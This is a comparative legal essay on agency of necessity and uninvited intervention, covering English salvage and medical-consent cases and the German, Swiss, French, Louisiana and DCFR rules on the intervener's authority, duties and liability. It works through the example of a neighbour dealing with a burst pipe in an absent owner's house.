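The master in *The Gratitudine* had a good excuse for not consulting the fruit's owners, since a letter to London and a reply could take weeks. Later judges examined that excuse more closely. In *The Bonaparte* (1853), the Privy Council, which then heard Admiralty appeals, considered whether a master could pledge his cargo without contacting its owner. Given the distance between Sweden and England and the time that passed before the repairs were complete, it concluded that he should at least have tried.

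Ten years later Lord Kingsdown gave the reason for this rule in another Privy Council appeal, *The Hamburg*. In a passage that the Court of Appeal relied on in *The Choko Star*, he said that the law makes the master an agent because something has to be done and nobody with authority is there to decide. If the owners can give their own orders, the master has no such authority, because "the necessity which creates it does not arise". So an agent who could have asked the owners but failed to do so never had authority to act.

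This is harsher than the German rule, under which an intervener who fails to notify the principal can still recover her expenses if she did what he wanted. It is also harsh on third parties. In both *The Hamburg* and *The Onward* (1873), the lenders lost their security over the cargo because the master had failed to write.

Under Lord Kingsdown's test, a master had to write to the owner only if he could expect an answer "within a time not inconvenient" in the circumstances. Lord Kingsdown imagined a case with a single owner whom the master knows and who lives near the port, a cargo that will keep, and a large loan. The master obviously has to ask in that case, but obviously doesn't if all those facts are reversed.

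As communications improve, fewer cases could meet the same test, even if no judge changes it. Suppose that fruit will last for ten more days and a reply by letter takes three weeks. The master cannot usefully ask for instructions, so he may have authority to sell. If a telegram gets a reply the next day, he will still have nine days left, so he has no authority until he has tried to ask. With a telephone, he needs only a few minutes to ask.

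In *Gwilliam v Twist* (1895), a policeman stopped a horse-drawn bus because he thought the driver was drunk. The driver and conductor let a bystander drive it back to the yard, about a quarter of a mile away, and his careless driving injured someone on the way. The victim sued the bus's owners, arguing that the crew had been agents of necessity with power to appoint a substitute driver. The claim succeeded at first but failed in the Court of Appeal, because the owners were close enough for someone to send them a message and the bus could have waited in the meantime.

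In the other decision, the Court of Appeal's *B. Springer v. Great Western Railway Company* (1920), tomatoes from the Channel Islands had reached Weymouth late because of bad weather, and a strike then held up the unloading. When the railway's staff found that some were going bad, they sold them locally without asking the owner. The railway had custody of the tomatoes and the spoilage was real, but it had to pay the owner damages because its staff could have contacted him during the delay, and he might have preferred to collect the tomatoes himself.

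*Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* argues that the main obstacle to agency of necessity is the strict and narrow test of whether the action was necessary, not the telephone. The older cases give this some support. In *Prager*, *Sachs* and *Munro*, the seller could not get an answer from the owner but still lost because the goods did not need selling. Communication mattered more in *Gwilliam* and *Springer*, where there was at least some urgency. An agent must show both that the action was necessary and that she could not get an answer from the owner, and a modern agent with a phone will often fail to show the second even if she can show the first.

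In some emergencies, there is still no time to ask. Lord Justice Parker gave two examples in *The Choko Star*: the master may not know who owns the cargo, or any delay may put the ship in more danger. A master can also be acting for a great many cargo owners. The *Mangola* was carrying goods for more than a hundred, and in *The Troilus* (1951) Lord Porter thought a master with a mixed cargo deserved considerable latitude because contacting all the owners would take so long.

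A principal may also answer without deciding anything. If the owner of the flooded house tells his neighbour "I'm boarding, I'll call you back", he knows about the flood, but she still has no instructions. She seems to meet Slade's second condition, because it is enough that she cannot practicably obtain instructions, even if she can reach him. Her authority to act would be harder to establish on Lord Sumption's wording, since communication was plainly possible.

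### Binding the owner and claiming expenses

The most important modern limit on agency of necessity comes from the House of Lords' decision in *China Pacific S.A. v Food Corporation of India (Winson)* (1981, reported 1982), a case about wheat that salvors had stored in Manila. The case involved two sets of contracts, and Lord Diplock's reasoning is easiest to understand through the difference between them.

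The first was the salvage contract for the *Winson*, which ran onto a reef in the South China Sea on 21 January 1975. A day later the salvors had a contract with both the shipowner and the Food Corporation of India, which owned the ship's cargo of wheat. The master had signed for the Corporation as its agent of necessity, and nobody disputed his authority to do so. The salvors therefore had rights directly against the Corporation, although it had not chosen them.

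The salvors then took 15,429 tonnes of wheat off the ship and needed dry storage for it. They hired space in their own names, in a vessel in Manila harbour and in a warehouse ashore. The warehouse could claim its charges only from the salvors, who claimed $110,982 from the Corporation.

The Corporation had known throughout that the wheat was in store, so the salvors could not claim that they had been unable to contact the Corporation. The Court of Appeal had thought this defeated their claim. Lord Diplock accepted that it might have done so if the warehouse had been suing the Corporation on a contract made in the Corporation's name, because English law is "economical" in recognising agency of necessity. But the salvors only wanted to recover what they had spent on storage. For that, it was enough that they were looking after the Corporation's goods, that the storage was necessary, and that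 the Corporation had given no instructions when it learned of the situation.

| | Master signs with salvors | Salvors hire a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| In whose name? | The cargo owner's | Their own |
| Who can sue the cargo owner? | The salvors, on the contract | The salvors, for their expenses |
| Must the owner be out of reach? | Yes, so far as is practicable | No, silence after learning the facts is enough |
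| Basis of the claim | Agency of necessity | Custody of the owner's goods |

It makes sense to be stricter when the master signs a contract on someone else's behalf. Someone who spends her own money has a reason to keep the bill down, because she may not get it back. An agent who signs in the principal's name risks much less, and the principal may be bound by an arbitration clause and owe money to someone he would never have dealt with. If he can be reached by phone, there is little reason to let an agent bind him without asking.

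Lord Diplock's distinction also changes how we read the older cases. A railway that lodges an uncollected horse at a stable and then asks the horse's owner for the cost is claiming expenses, although Thomson Reuters still present that case as agency of necessity. The *Mangola* case was not an agency case on his usage either, because the ship's owner was charging for its own ship's voyage and had made no contract with anybody else on behalf of the flour's owner.

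The sale cases are harder to classify. In *Springer*, *Prager*, *Sachs* and *Munro*, the supposed agents were trying to justify selling the owner's goods, and nobody was suing the owner for a price or for expenses. These cases are closer to those in which an agent binds a principal, because a valid sale transfers the owner's property to a stranger. Judges therefore have good reason to apply the stricter conditions to them.

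### *The Choko Star* and the Salvage Convention

In May 1986 the *Choko Star* ran aground in the River Parana in Argentina while carrying soya beans and sunflower seed to Italy. Three days later her master signed Lloyd's Open Form, a standard contract, with a firm of European salvors, who refloated the ship. The form named him as agent for the cargo as well as the ship. The cargo's owners complained that he had no authority to sign for them and that he should have hired local tugs or salvors.

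They accepted that they would have owed the salvors a reward under general maritime law even without a contract. They disputed whether this contract, under which an arbitrator had fixed the reward, bound them.

Mr Justice Sheen decided for the salvors. He thought that if the master could hire salvors on reasonable terms for the shipowner, he must be able to do the same for the cargo owners. This authority would be implied, meaning that it came with the master's role without being stated, and it would exist even if he could easily have consulted the cargo owners. The salvors argued on appeal that it would exist even if the cargo owners' representative was on board and the master did not ask him.

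The Court of Appeal rejected this. A shipowner appoints the master, but a cargo owner only has a contract with the shipowner for the carriage of the goods. In *The Onward*, Sir Robert Phillimore had called the master the "appointed agent" of the shipowner and the "involuntary agent" of the cargo owner. Parker also reasoned that two cargo owners who knew of good local salvors would hardly have said "of course" if asked whether the master could go ahead without consulting them. The salvage contract would therefore bind the cargo owners only if the salvors could prove a true agency of necessity, and the court did not decide whether they could.

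The salvors objected that they could hardly check whom the master had telephoned before they helped a ship in danger. Parker replied that in many urgent cases the master would have no time to consult anyone, so he would have authority anyway. That is true, but salvors cannot be sure the master had authority until a court has gone through the facts. *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity* points out that a third party also cannot safely rely on an agent's own account of his authority. The doctrine exists so that people can act quickly, but it leaves the salvor unsure whether he has a contract.

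A commentary on the case, *Salvaging the Law of Agency*, described a conflict between legal principle and commercial needs and concluded that principle had won "for the time being". Principle prevailed only briefly. Parker and Slade had both mentioned article 6 of the International Convention on Salvage of 1989, which was not yet part of English law. They thought such a rule might be an improvement, but Slade held that introducing it was not the court's role.

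Article 6(2), which Conventus Law quotes, gives the master or the shipowner authority to make salvage contracts for the owner of property on board. It does not require that the owner be impossible to contact. The Merchant Shipping Act 1995 made the article English law, as *Understanding Agency* notes. A master today can therefore bind cargo owners to a salvage contract without relying on agency of necessity.

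The owners still have some protection, since article 7 allows a contract made under the influence of danger to be annulled or modified if its terms are inequitable. The check on the master now comes after the rescue instead of before it, which suits salvage because hesitation can lose the ship. However, article 6(2) covers only salvage contracts, so a master who wants to sell the cargo, or to hire a warehouse in its owner's name, still has to meet the old conditions.

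### An appointed agent in an emergency

Someone who already works for the principal may also be able to justify an emergency contract under her ordinary authority. In *The Unique Mariner* (1978), the managers of a grounded ship told its master that a tug was coming from Singapore. He mistook a different tug for it and signed a salvage agreement with its captain. Mr Justice Brandon held that a master's implied authority covers whatever is necessary for the safety of the ship, unless the owners have restricted it.

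He also held that an outsider can rely on the master's apparent authority, meaning the authority the master seems to have because of the position the shipowner has put him in. A private restriction on that authority does not affect a salvor who neither knows nor should know about it. This solves the salvors' problem of proof against the shipowner, but not against the cargo's owners, who have not put the master in any such position.

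American law deals with emergencies mainly through the agent's existing authority. Section 47 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, applied when an agent faced an unforeseen situation that her instructions did not cover and could not practicably contact the principal. She could then do what she reasonably believed necessary to prevent a substantial loss to the interests in her charge. The bank in *Hawtayne v Bourne* would have had a better argument under this rule, at least if the manager could not reach the owners, because the miners were about to take the equipment he was supposed to look after.

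The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) has no separate section on emergencies, but section 2.02 gives an agent authority for acts that are necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when she decides what to do. An emergency is one of the facts she considers when interpreting her instructions. For example, a caretaker told to keep a warehouse locked can reasonably conclude that the instruction does not apply to the fire brigade.

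Neither version gives authority to a stranger such as the neighbour, who has no instructions to interpret. *Agency Reasoning* (Reynolds and Tan, 2018) quotes the opening definition of the *Restatement (Third)*, which requires both people to agree that one will act for the other.

### A separate doctrine or ordinary authority?

Some lawyers doubt that English law needs agency of necessity as a separate idea. Reynolds and Tan call it "nearly but not quite obsolete". They think the old cases about masters who repaired, mortgaged or sold ships far from home would now fall within implied and apparent authority. In 1952 one judge called the whole doctrine a "strange notion". The name has also covered very different things, including, until 1970, the power of certain wives to buy necessities on their husbands' credit.

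*Understanding Agency* treats the need to protect the principal's interests as a ground for agency separate from his consent. This view is supported by *The Hamburg*, in which Lord Kingsdown described the law as imposing the role of agent on the master.

Reynolds and Tan's explanation works well for contracts about the ship, since the shipowner chose the master and gave him a job to do. It works less well for the cargo, whose owner has not appointed the master or led the salvors to believe anything about him. The Court of Appeal also refused in 1990 to imply a general authority. As a compromise, Slade was willing to read into the contract of carriage a term that gives the master authority when the four conditions are met, so that the cargo's owner can be said to have agreed to it in advance.

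The choice between these explanations would matter if a contract of carriage stated that the master may never bind the cargo's owner. On Slade's approach, the master would have no authority, because a court does not imply a term that contradicts an express one. If necessity is an independent ground of authority, the master might still bind the owner in a desperate case, although it would be odd to protect the owner's interests by overriding the owner's decision about who may contract for him.

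The distinction between authority implied from instructions and authority based on necessity alone matters even more for people with no contract at all. Suppose the owner had hired a letting agent to look after the flooded house and arrange small repairs. If the agent could not reach the owner, a court could read her instructions as covering an urgent call to the plumber, who could then bill the owner directly. The neighbour can rely only on necessity as an independent ground, and after Scrutton's remarks about finders she would be unwise to count on it. The plumber would do better to ask the neighbour to order the repair in her own name.

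## What if the person has refused help or cannot decide?

Suppose the owner of the flooded house learns about the water by phone and tells his neighbour to keep out. She thinks he is being foolish and goes in anyway. She has very likely lost her claim for the plumber's bill, and she may also owe him money.

Section 678 of the *German Civil Code* (2002), in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text, applies when an intervener takes on the business against the principal's real or presumed will and ought to have realised this. She must then pay for any damage the intervention causes, even if she is not otherwise at fault. Suppose she turns the stopcock gently, but it is so corroded that it snaps and the water brings down a ceiling. She is liable even though a plumber might have snapped it too, because her fault was going in at all.

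The words "ought to have realised" protect an honest helper. In Germany, the neighbour who repaired the house due for demolition cannot recover her €400, but she does not owe the owner damages either, because she had no way of knowing about the demolition.

Section 680 gives her more protection in an emergency. If she is trying to avert imminent danger to the principal, she is liable only for intent and gross negligence, and German lawyers generally apply this standard to whether she should have noticed his refusal. If she misreads an ambiguous text message while water is running down the stairs, she is probably not liable.

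Under article 420(3) of the Swiss *The Code of Obligations* (1911), reproduced by droit-bilingue.ch, an intervener who acts against the principal's express or otherwise recognisable will is liable even for chance events, unless she can prove that they would have happened without her. If an owner has forbidden his neighbour to touch his car, and she moves it from the flooding garage to the street, where a branch falls on it, she has to pay for the dent. A German court might well reach the same result, but the owner would have to prove that her intervention caused the damage.

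### Refusals that the law disregards

Swiss law drops this extra liability if the principal's prohibition was immoral or illegal. The German exception is more precise. Section 679 disregards the principal's contrary wishes if, without the intervention, he would have failed to perform on time either a duty whose performance is in the public interest or a statutory duty to maintain someone. Section 683 then lets the intervener recover her expenses even though the principal refused help.

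Suppose the flood has undermined the owner's garden wall, which now leans over the pavement, and he refuses to spend anything on it. Because he has a legal duty to keep the wall from injuring passers-by, the neighbour can have it propped up and send him the bill. She could not do the same for his floorboards, since nobody has a duty to keep his own floor dry. The words "in good time" also mean that she should leave the wall alone if a builder is coming that afternoon and it will stand until then, because the owner is performing his duty.

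The maintenance exception covers a father who pays nothing towards his child's support. If a neighbour feeds the child, the father cannot defeat her claim by proving that he told her not to. The duty of support has to come from statute, so a man who has promised to support a friend can still forbid others to provide that support for him.

This exception has Roman roots. Sheehan notes that Roman law generally refused repayment to someone who acted against the principal's express wishes, but made exceptions for funeral expenses and for repairs to the road outside a rented house. Other people had a stake in both, since neighbours need the dead buried whatever the heir thinks about the cost, and everyone who walks along a road benefits from its repair. The DCFR has a similar exception for performing another person's duty, but only if performance is urgently required as a matter of overriding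 public interest.

In all these cases the principal was obliged to have the thing done. The law overrides only his choice of who does it and when, which intrudes on him less than imposing something he was free to refuse.

### Rescue from suicide

A passer-by ruins his own phone while pulling a man out of a river. The man had intended to die and says so. If the man's will counts, section 683 gives the passer-by no claim for the phone.

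Most German lawyers nevertheless want to give the rescuer of a suicidal person a claim for expenses, but they disagree about why. Some rely on section 679, because the public has an interest in preserving life. But the wording of that section requires a duty of the principal that would otherwise go unperformed, and nobody has a legal duty to stay alive. Others apply the section by analogy or treat the wish to die as immoral and therefore irrelevant. Still others argue that a person in an acute crisis is often not deciding freely, so the law does not have to respect his refusal. They rely instead on his presumed will, which is that someone should save him.

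The choice between these explanations matters when the decision was free. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised a right to a self-determined death and struck down a criminal ban on providing assisted suicide as a regular service. It has since been hard to call a freely formed wish to die immoral, or to override it because the public would prefer the person to live. Partly because of this right, Hager (2024) argues in *Der Retter des Suizidenten*, contrary to the prevailing opinion, that the rescued person's will is decisive.

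Hager's view is more consistent with the rest of the code, but it is hard on rescuers. A passer-by has a few seconds to act and cannot tell a considered decision from a crisis. If the decision turns out to have been made freely, the rescuer loses his claim although he did nothing wrong, like the neighbour who repaired the doomed house. Hager also looks to tort law and statutory accident insurance for compensation. Insurance seems the better answer, since it would be odd to charge the rescued man for help he had a right to refuse, and unfair to leave the rescuer with the loss.

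The rescued man would struggle to claim damages from the passer-by. Under sections 678 and 680 he would have to show that the passer-by was grossly negligent in failing to recognise that he had freely refused help. He would also need to have suffered damage. *Schicksalhafte Begegnungen* (Ludyga and Heintz, 2021), a model law exam, treats it as controversial whether a prolonged or preserved life can be damage at all. The Federal Court of Justice had decided in 2019 that it cannot, rejecting a son's claim against a doctor who had kept his father alive by tube feeding.

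German criminal courts have also tried doctors who did not intervene. In the *Wittig* case of 1984, a doctor found an elderly patient unconscious after a suicide attempt. She had left a note asking him not to send her to hospital, and he stayed with her until she died. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his acquittal, but reasoned that once a patient loses consciousness, the decision in principle passes to the doctor, who cannot simply defer to the patient's wishes. Lorenz (2019), in *Criminal Liability of Third Parties with Regard to Free-Responsible Suicide*, quotes a law professor who approved of the result but thought the judgment had "opened the way for many future wrong decisions". In 2019 the same court upheld the acquittals of two other doctors who had respected free decisions to die.

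The 1984 reasoning is hard to defend because it lets a patient's refusal lapse when she loses consciousness, which is when she can no longer repeat it.

### Patients who cannot decide

In *Re F* (1989), the English case in which Lord Goff set out the general principle of necessity, doctors proposed to sterilise a 36-year-old woman who could not consent to medical treatment because of a mental disability. No court could consent for her, because the royal power to protect adults of unsound mind had lapsed in 1960 and Parliament had not replaced it for medical decisions. The lawyer for the Official Solicitor, who represents people in her position, argued that nobody could lawfully treat or care for such a patient.

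Lord Goff found this startling, because it would also have made it unlawful to nurse a man who had lost his speech in a stroke. In his speech in the House of Lords he derived two conditions from the cases on agency of necessity:

1. there must be a necessity to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person; and
2. the action must be one that a reasonable person would take in all the circumstances, acting in that person's best interests.

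He added that necessity never justifies officious intervention. For example, a person may not intervene if someone more appropriate is available and willing to act, or if doing so would go against the known wishes of the person she wants to help, "to the extent that he is capable of rationally forming such a wish". So a bystander at a road accident must make way for the ambulance crew, and neither may force treatment on a man who is conscious, understands his position and refuses it.

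How much the intervener may do depends on how long the incapacity will last. A surgeon treating someone knocked out in an accident should do only what is reasonably required before the patient wakes up and can decide about the rest himself. If the patient is permanently incapable, there is no point in waiting, so the carer may do whatever is in the patient's best interests, including ordinary dental treatment and help with dressing. On this point Lord Goff disagreed with a Court of Appeal judge who had wanted proof that each treatment was necessary.

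This greatly extends the principle of necessity. The second condition is now the main limit on intervention, and Lord Goff gave doctors considerable freedom under it. A doctor had to act in accordance with a responsible body of medical opinion, the same test that courts used for negligence. He called it good practice to consult relatives, but did not require it.

He was more cautious about sterilisation. In an earlier case, a well-qualified doctor and a caring mother had both wanted to sterilise a girl, but a court found that the operation was not in her interests. He therefore thought doctors should ask a court to declare the operation lawful beforehand, after a hearing at which the patient was independently represented. Lord Griffiths wanted to make the court's approval a legal requirement, but the other judges thought they had no power to do so. F's operation went ahead with a declaration.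 When a decision is irreversible and not urgent, an intervener should get a second opinion rather than rely on their own good faith.

Parliament replaced much of this with the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Section 5 protects someone who cares for or treats a person after taking reasonable steps to find out whether he can make the decision himself. She must reasonably believe that he cannot, and that her actions are in his best interests. The law then treats her as if he had been able to consent and had done so. According to the Act's official notes, this protection covers civil claims, such as battery (touching someone unlawfully), and criminal charges, including theft. She remains liable if she is negligent.

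Section 4 changes the meaning of best interests. The person deciding must consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity and when, and must involve him in the decision as far as practicable. She must also consider his past and present wishes, especially anything he wrote while he had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced him. Where practicable and appropriate, she must take into account the views of his carers and anyone he has named. This is much closer to the civil lawyers' presumed will than Lord Goff's test was, although the patient's wishes are still only one consideration.

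Neither section includes Lord Goff's limit on intervening when someone more suitable is available. Section 6 keeps part of it: a carer cannot override a decision made by the patient's chosen attorney or a court-appointed deputy acting within their authority. She may still give life-sustaining treatment while someone asks a court to settle the dispute.

Section 8 of the Act also allows a carer to pledge the patient's credit for a protected act that costs money, a power that English judges had been very reluctant to give strangers. The neighbour had little hope of binding the owner of the flooded house when he was merely abroad. If he is instead at home with severe dementia, she can argue that keeping his home habitable is part of caring for him, and order the plumber at his expense.

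### A refusal written in advance

Georgette Malette, aged 57, arrived unconscious and bleeding heavily at a hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, on 30 June 1979, after a head-on collision that killed her husband. Dr David Shulman, the emergency doctor on duty, gave her fluids to keep up her blood volume. A nurse then found a card in her purse. Mrs Malette had signed it, but it had no date or witness. On it she identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness, refused blood "under any circumstances", stated that she fully realised the implications, and accepted several alternatives.

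Her blood pressure fell sharply, and Dr Shulman gave her transfusions himself. About three hours later her daughter arrived, confirmed that her mother would not want blood, and signed a document forbidding it, but he continued the transfusions. Mrs Malette recovered well and sued him for battery.

The trial judge found that Dr Shulman had acted competently and in good faith and might well have saved Mrs Malette's life, but awarded her $20,000 for mental distress. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). Dr Shulman's lawyer had argued for a nominal sum because the treatment was so successful, and Justice Robins thought the argument had some force, but not enough to justify changing the award.

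Robins accepted that doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency, on the assumption that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want the help. Without the card, Dr Shulman could lawfully have given his patient a transfusion. But once a doctor knows that a patient has refused, he can no longer make that assumption, however foolish he or most other people think the decision is.

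The first of Dr Shulman's two main arguments was that a refusal should count only if a doctor has explained the risks to the patient, which was impossible here. Robins answered that Mrs Malette had written her instructions for exactly the situation in which she could not have that conversation. He left open whether the law ever requires an informed refusal in other circumstances.

The second argument was that the card might not express her wishes. She might have changed her religion, signed under pressure from her family, or changed her mind if she had known that she was about to die. Robins agreed with the trial judge that these doubts were honest but "not rationally founded on the evidence". Nobody questioned that the card was hers. It clearly refused a single, well-known procedure, and she showed that she still meant it by carrying it. If there had been evidence that the card did not express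 her wishes, Dr Shulman could have treated her like any other emergency patient.

Robins also addressed the fear that a doctor will face a claim whatever he does. If he follows the card and the patient dies, her family cannot later sue him on the ground that she did not mean it. People who carry such cards have to accept the consequences.

The court expressly excluded suicide from its ruling. Mrs Malette did not want to die; she believed that accepting blood would deprive her of eternal life. The judgment therefore does not settle the case of the man in the river, but the distinction doesn't prove that his refusal counts for less. Both might have decided freely, and respecting either decision could have led to death. The better reason for treating the cases differently is that her card gave a doctor good evidence of a settled decision, while a passer-by on a riverbank usually has no such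 evidence.

### Prohibiting salvage

The owner of a ship in danger can also refuse help. Article 19 of the Salvage Convention of 1989 denies payment under the Convention to salvors who carry on despite the "express and reasonable prohibition" of the ship's owner or master. A master can reasonably send other salvors away if the weather is calm and his own company's tug is an hour away. If he sends them away while the ship is breaking up on the rocks, they can ignore him and still claim a reward.

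The owner of other property in danger has the same right of refusal, but only if the property has never been on board the ship. The owner of soya beans in a grounded ship therefore cannot deprive the salvors of their reward by telling them to leave the beans alone. Salvors could hardly refloat a ship and leave one owner's cargo behind. The rule also fits article 6, which lets the master sign a salvage contract for the cargo.

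Mrs Malette's refusal did not have to be reasonable. Lord Goff's phrase about "rationally forming" a wish could have let English doctors dismiss a refusal they found irrational, but section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act prevents this by providing that an unwise decision is not in itself a sign of incapacity. A ship's owner has a weaker case for being left alone, because he stands to lose only property, and his decision may also endanger the crew, the cargo and the coast.

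### How much evidence of refusal is enough?

Dr Shulman could not ask his patient whether she meant what was on the card. Under the Ontario rule, he had to obey it unless the evidence contradicted it. English law now comes close to the reverse. Under section 26 of the Mental Capacity Act, a person who gives treatment is liable for doing so only if he is satisfied, at the time, that the patient has made a valid advance decision that applies to it. Section 25 requires a refusal of life-sustaining treatment to be in a signed and witnessed document, with a statement that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk.

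Mrs Malette's card had no witness, so it would not bind an English doctor today. He would still have to consider it as written evidence of her wishes, and he might conclude that a transfusion was not in her best interests. But if he reasonably concluded that it was, she would have no claim for battery.

There is a good argument for resolving doubts in favour of treatment. A patient who receives blood against her will has suffered a serious wrong, but she survives and can complain of it. If she had changed her mind and forgotten the card in her purse, obeying it would kill her by mistake. But Robins had a strong answer. Anyone can imagine that an absent or unconscious person has changed her mind, and if that possibility were enough to override a refusal, no advance refusal would ever work.

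The English formalities are a reasonable solution, because a doctor can look for a witness's signature in seconds. They have the patient do the checking earlier, while she still can. But they disadvantage people who have made up their minds and have not heard of the formalities.

A relative's word is weaker evidence than the patient's own. Robins treated the daughter's objection only as confirmation of the card, and declined to say whether it would have been enough on its own. In England, a doctor must consult relatives where practicable, but they cannot veto treatment unless the patient or a court has given them that power.

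Outside medicine, the evidence of refusal that the law requires depends on what the intervener stands to lose. Salvors keep their reward unless the prohibition was express, so they need not guess what a silent master wants. In Germany, the neighbour can lose her right to expenses because of a refusal she didn't know about, but she owes damages only if she should have recognised it. The Swiss rule on accidents likewise applies only if she could have recognised the person's will.

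Suppose, finally, that the neighbour finds an undated note in the owner's handwriting taped inside his front window: "Nobody is to enter this house while I am away." The wording is as absolute as that on Mrs Malette's card. But Mrs Malette was plainly writing about medical emergencies, while the owner was probably thinking of guests and estate agents. With water running under the door and no answer from his phone, the neighbour can reasonably conclude that he did not have a burst pipe in mind. She could not conclude that if the note had said to leave a burst pipe alone because the house was being demolished on Monday.

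## What does the intervener owe once the intervention has begun?

Private law does not normally require anyone to protect an absent owner's property, so the neighbour would have owed him nothing if she had stayed at home. Once she has climbed through the window to intervene, she owes him substantial duties, most of which last until he or someone acting for him can take over.

Sections 677 and 681 of the German civil code set out the intervener's duties. The main French provision is article 1301-1, which appears in French and English in French Business Law's *Article 1301-1 of the French Civil Code*. In Louisiana, the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 2294. Duties of the manager; notice to the owner* (1995) covers notice, and its *Art. 2295. Duties of the manager; liability for loss* (1995) covers care. The DCFR, the model rules by von Bar and colleagues, lists the duties most fully, in articles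 V.–2:101 to 2:103.

| Duty | Germany | France | Louisiana | DCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manner of acting | As his interests require, with regard to his real or presumed will | With all the care of a reasonable person | With the care of a prudent administrator | With reasonable care, and as she can expect him to wish |
| Notice | As soon as appropriate | Not mentioned | When the circumstances warrant it | So far as possible and reasonable |
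| Waiting for his decision | Unless delay is dangerous | Not mentioned | Unless there is immediate danger | She must seek his consent to further acts |
| Carrying on | Not mentioned | Until he or his successor can take over | Not mentioned | No stopping without good reason |
| Account and handing over | As under a mandate | As under a mandate | Not in these two articles | Without undue delay |

Suppose it is nine o'clock on a January evening. The owner has not answered his phone, and the neighbour has just got in.

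### Nine o'clock: stopping the water

She finds the stopcock under the stairs, but it is old and won't close fully. The water slows to a steady trickle, so she needs a plumber tonight. A local firm's card is on the fridge, with "our plumber" written on it in the owner's handwriting.

Section 677, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text, requires her to act in line with his interests and wishes, so she should try that firm first, even if she prefers her own. If it cannot send anyone before morning, she can call another, because he would presumably accept an unfamiliar plumber to save his floor.

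This duty under section 677 concerns how she carries out the intervention, whereas the test in section 683 concerns her decision to step in. She may have been right to enter the house and still breach section 677 by letting the plumber break through a tiled wall when he could have reached the pipe from inside a cupboard.

The DCFR likewise requires the intervener to follow the wishes she can reasonably expect the person she is helping to have, but it makes an exception for someone who performs another person's urgent public duty. If she is propping up a garden wall that threatens passers-by, the owner's preference for leaving it alone does not limit how she does the work, though she must still take reasonable care.

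### Ten o'clock: telling the owner and waiting

She rang him before she went in, but he didn't answer, so she still has to tell him that she has taken the matter on. Under section 681 she must do this as soon as is appropriate. She can turn off the water first, but once she has called the plumber and has nothing else to do, she has no excuse for not sending a message that explains what has happened and what she has done about it.

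By ten the plumber has mended the burst. He points out that the rest of the pipe is just as corroded and offers to replace it for €900 while he is there, which would save the owner a second call-out charge. Although the offer is good, the water has stopped and the pipe will probably last a few more days, so in Germany and Louisiana the intervener has to wait for the owner's decision. The DCFR also requires her to seek his consent to further acts, as far as is possible and reasonable.

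The emergency justified only mending the burst. Before each new step, she has to consider again whether it can wait. If the owner still hasn't replied on Wednesday and the forecast for Thursday night is ten degrees below zero, delay has become dangerous again, and she may do as much of the work as the frost makes necessary.

Article 1301-1 mentions neither notice nor waiting. A French court could still find that a reasonable person would have sent a message, especially since doing so takes less than a minute. The court would have more trouble finding that she had to refuse the plumber's offer, because replacing the pipe is useful and the owner has not opposed it.

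### Midnight: she cannot simply go home

The plumber has left. The pane the intervener broke is still missing, so anyone could climb in, and the hall is soaked. She is tired and wants to go to bed.

In France she must carry on until the owner "or his successor" can take over, so if he dies on his journey she has to look after the house until his heir can. The DCFR is slightly less strict and allows her to stop for a good reason. An early shift at the hospital might be one, at least if she first boards up the window and asks someone else to look in.

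The German rule is less clear, and Jansen notes that lawyers have often discussed whether the intervener has to continue. Section 681 borrows three provisions from the law of mandate, on information, handing over and interest. It does not borrow section 671, which makes a person with a mandate liable if he gives it up at a bad moment without a compelling reason. An intervener who left at midnight with the window open would still breach section 677, because she must run the owner's affairs as his interests require. The two countries differ once the house is dry and locked. A German neighbour can then probably stop, whereas under the French text she remains responsible until the owner can see to things himself.

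One reason an intervener should have to finish, even though she had no duty to start, is that her presence affects what other people do. The man across the road also saw the water, but he went back to his television when he saw her lights in the hall. The owner, if he has read her message, may have decided not to ring his sister. The intervener also created a new danger by breaking the pane. But a cautious person who knows about the duty might choose not to start, and the French version gives that person more reason to hesitate than the DCFR does.

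### Seven in the morning: accounts and handing over

The owner lands at two in the morning, reads his messages and replies that his sister will be there at seven with a key. The neighbour now has the owner's instructions. She watches the house for five more hours, and the neighbour's duty to continue ends when the sister arrives.

She must still account to the owner for what she did that night. Section 681 refers to section 666, under which a person with a mandate must report, answer questions about progress, and render accounts when the work is over. Here she owes the owner a short description of what she did and the plumber's invoice. If she had instead spent a month running the owner's holiday flat, she would owe a list of every booking and payment.

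Section 667 then requires her to hand over everything she received for the work and everything she obtained from it. The plumber's guarantee belongs to the owner, and so does the €15 the plumber paid her for the old copper. If the plumber's firm also gave her a €20 voucher for bringing in a customer, she should hand that over too, since she got it by managing the owner's affairs. Under section 668, she owes interest if she uses the owner's money for herself. If she rescued €200 in wet banknotes from the hall table and spent €50 of it on herself, she owes the €50 plus a tiny amount of interest. The rule matters more for someone who has been collecting an absent owner's rents.

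French law reaches much the same result in one step, because article 1301 puts the intervener under "all the obligations of an agent", as translated in French Business Law's *Article 1301 of the French Civil Code*. The DCFR requires her to report, account and hand over anything she obtained, all without undue delay.

### What happens if she makes a mistake?

At nine, hurrying in the dark, she turned the wrong valve before she found the right one. A careful person would have read the label. The boiler ran dry and cracked, and a new one costs €2,400.

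An intervener is usually liable for negligence. droit-bilingue.ch's *Art. 420 II. Liability of the agent in general* (1911) states this rule for Switzerland, and the French and Louisiana standards of care are much the same. All these systems can be more lenient, in different ways, with someone who was trying to help.

German law holds her to a lower standard while she is averting imminent danger, making her liable only for intent and gross negligence (section 680). The English text titles this section "Agency of necessity", but it is unrelated to the common-law doctrine. Misreading a label while water runs down the stairs is ordinary negligence, so she pays nothing for the boiler. If she had smelled gas and struck a match to find the valve, that would be gross negligence, and she would have to pay for all the resulting damage.

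In France and Louisiana the standard stays the same, but the judge may reduce the damages. She was negligent, but a court could order her to pay €800 of the €2,400, or possibly less. French judges have had this power since 1804. The original article 1374, which Criminocorpus reproduces, allowed a reduction based on the circumstances that had led the intervener to take the matter on. The present text refers only to "the circumstances", so a judge can also consider how tired she was by midnight or how little the plumber told her.

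The Swiss article's leniency towards emergency helpers could mean either a lower standard or a smaller sum, since the text does not specify which.

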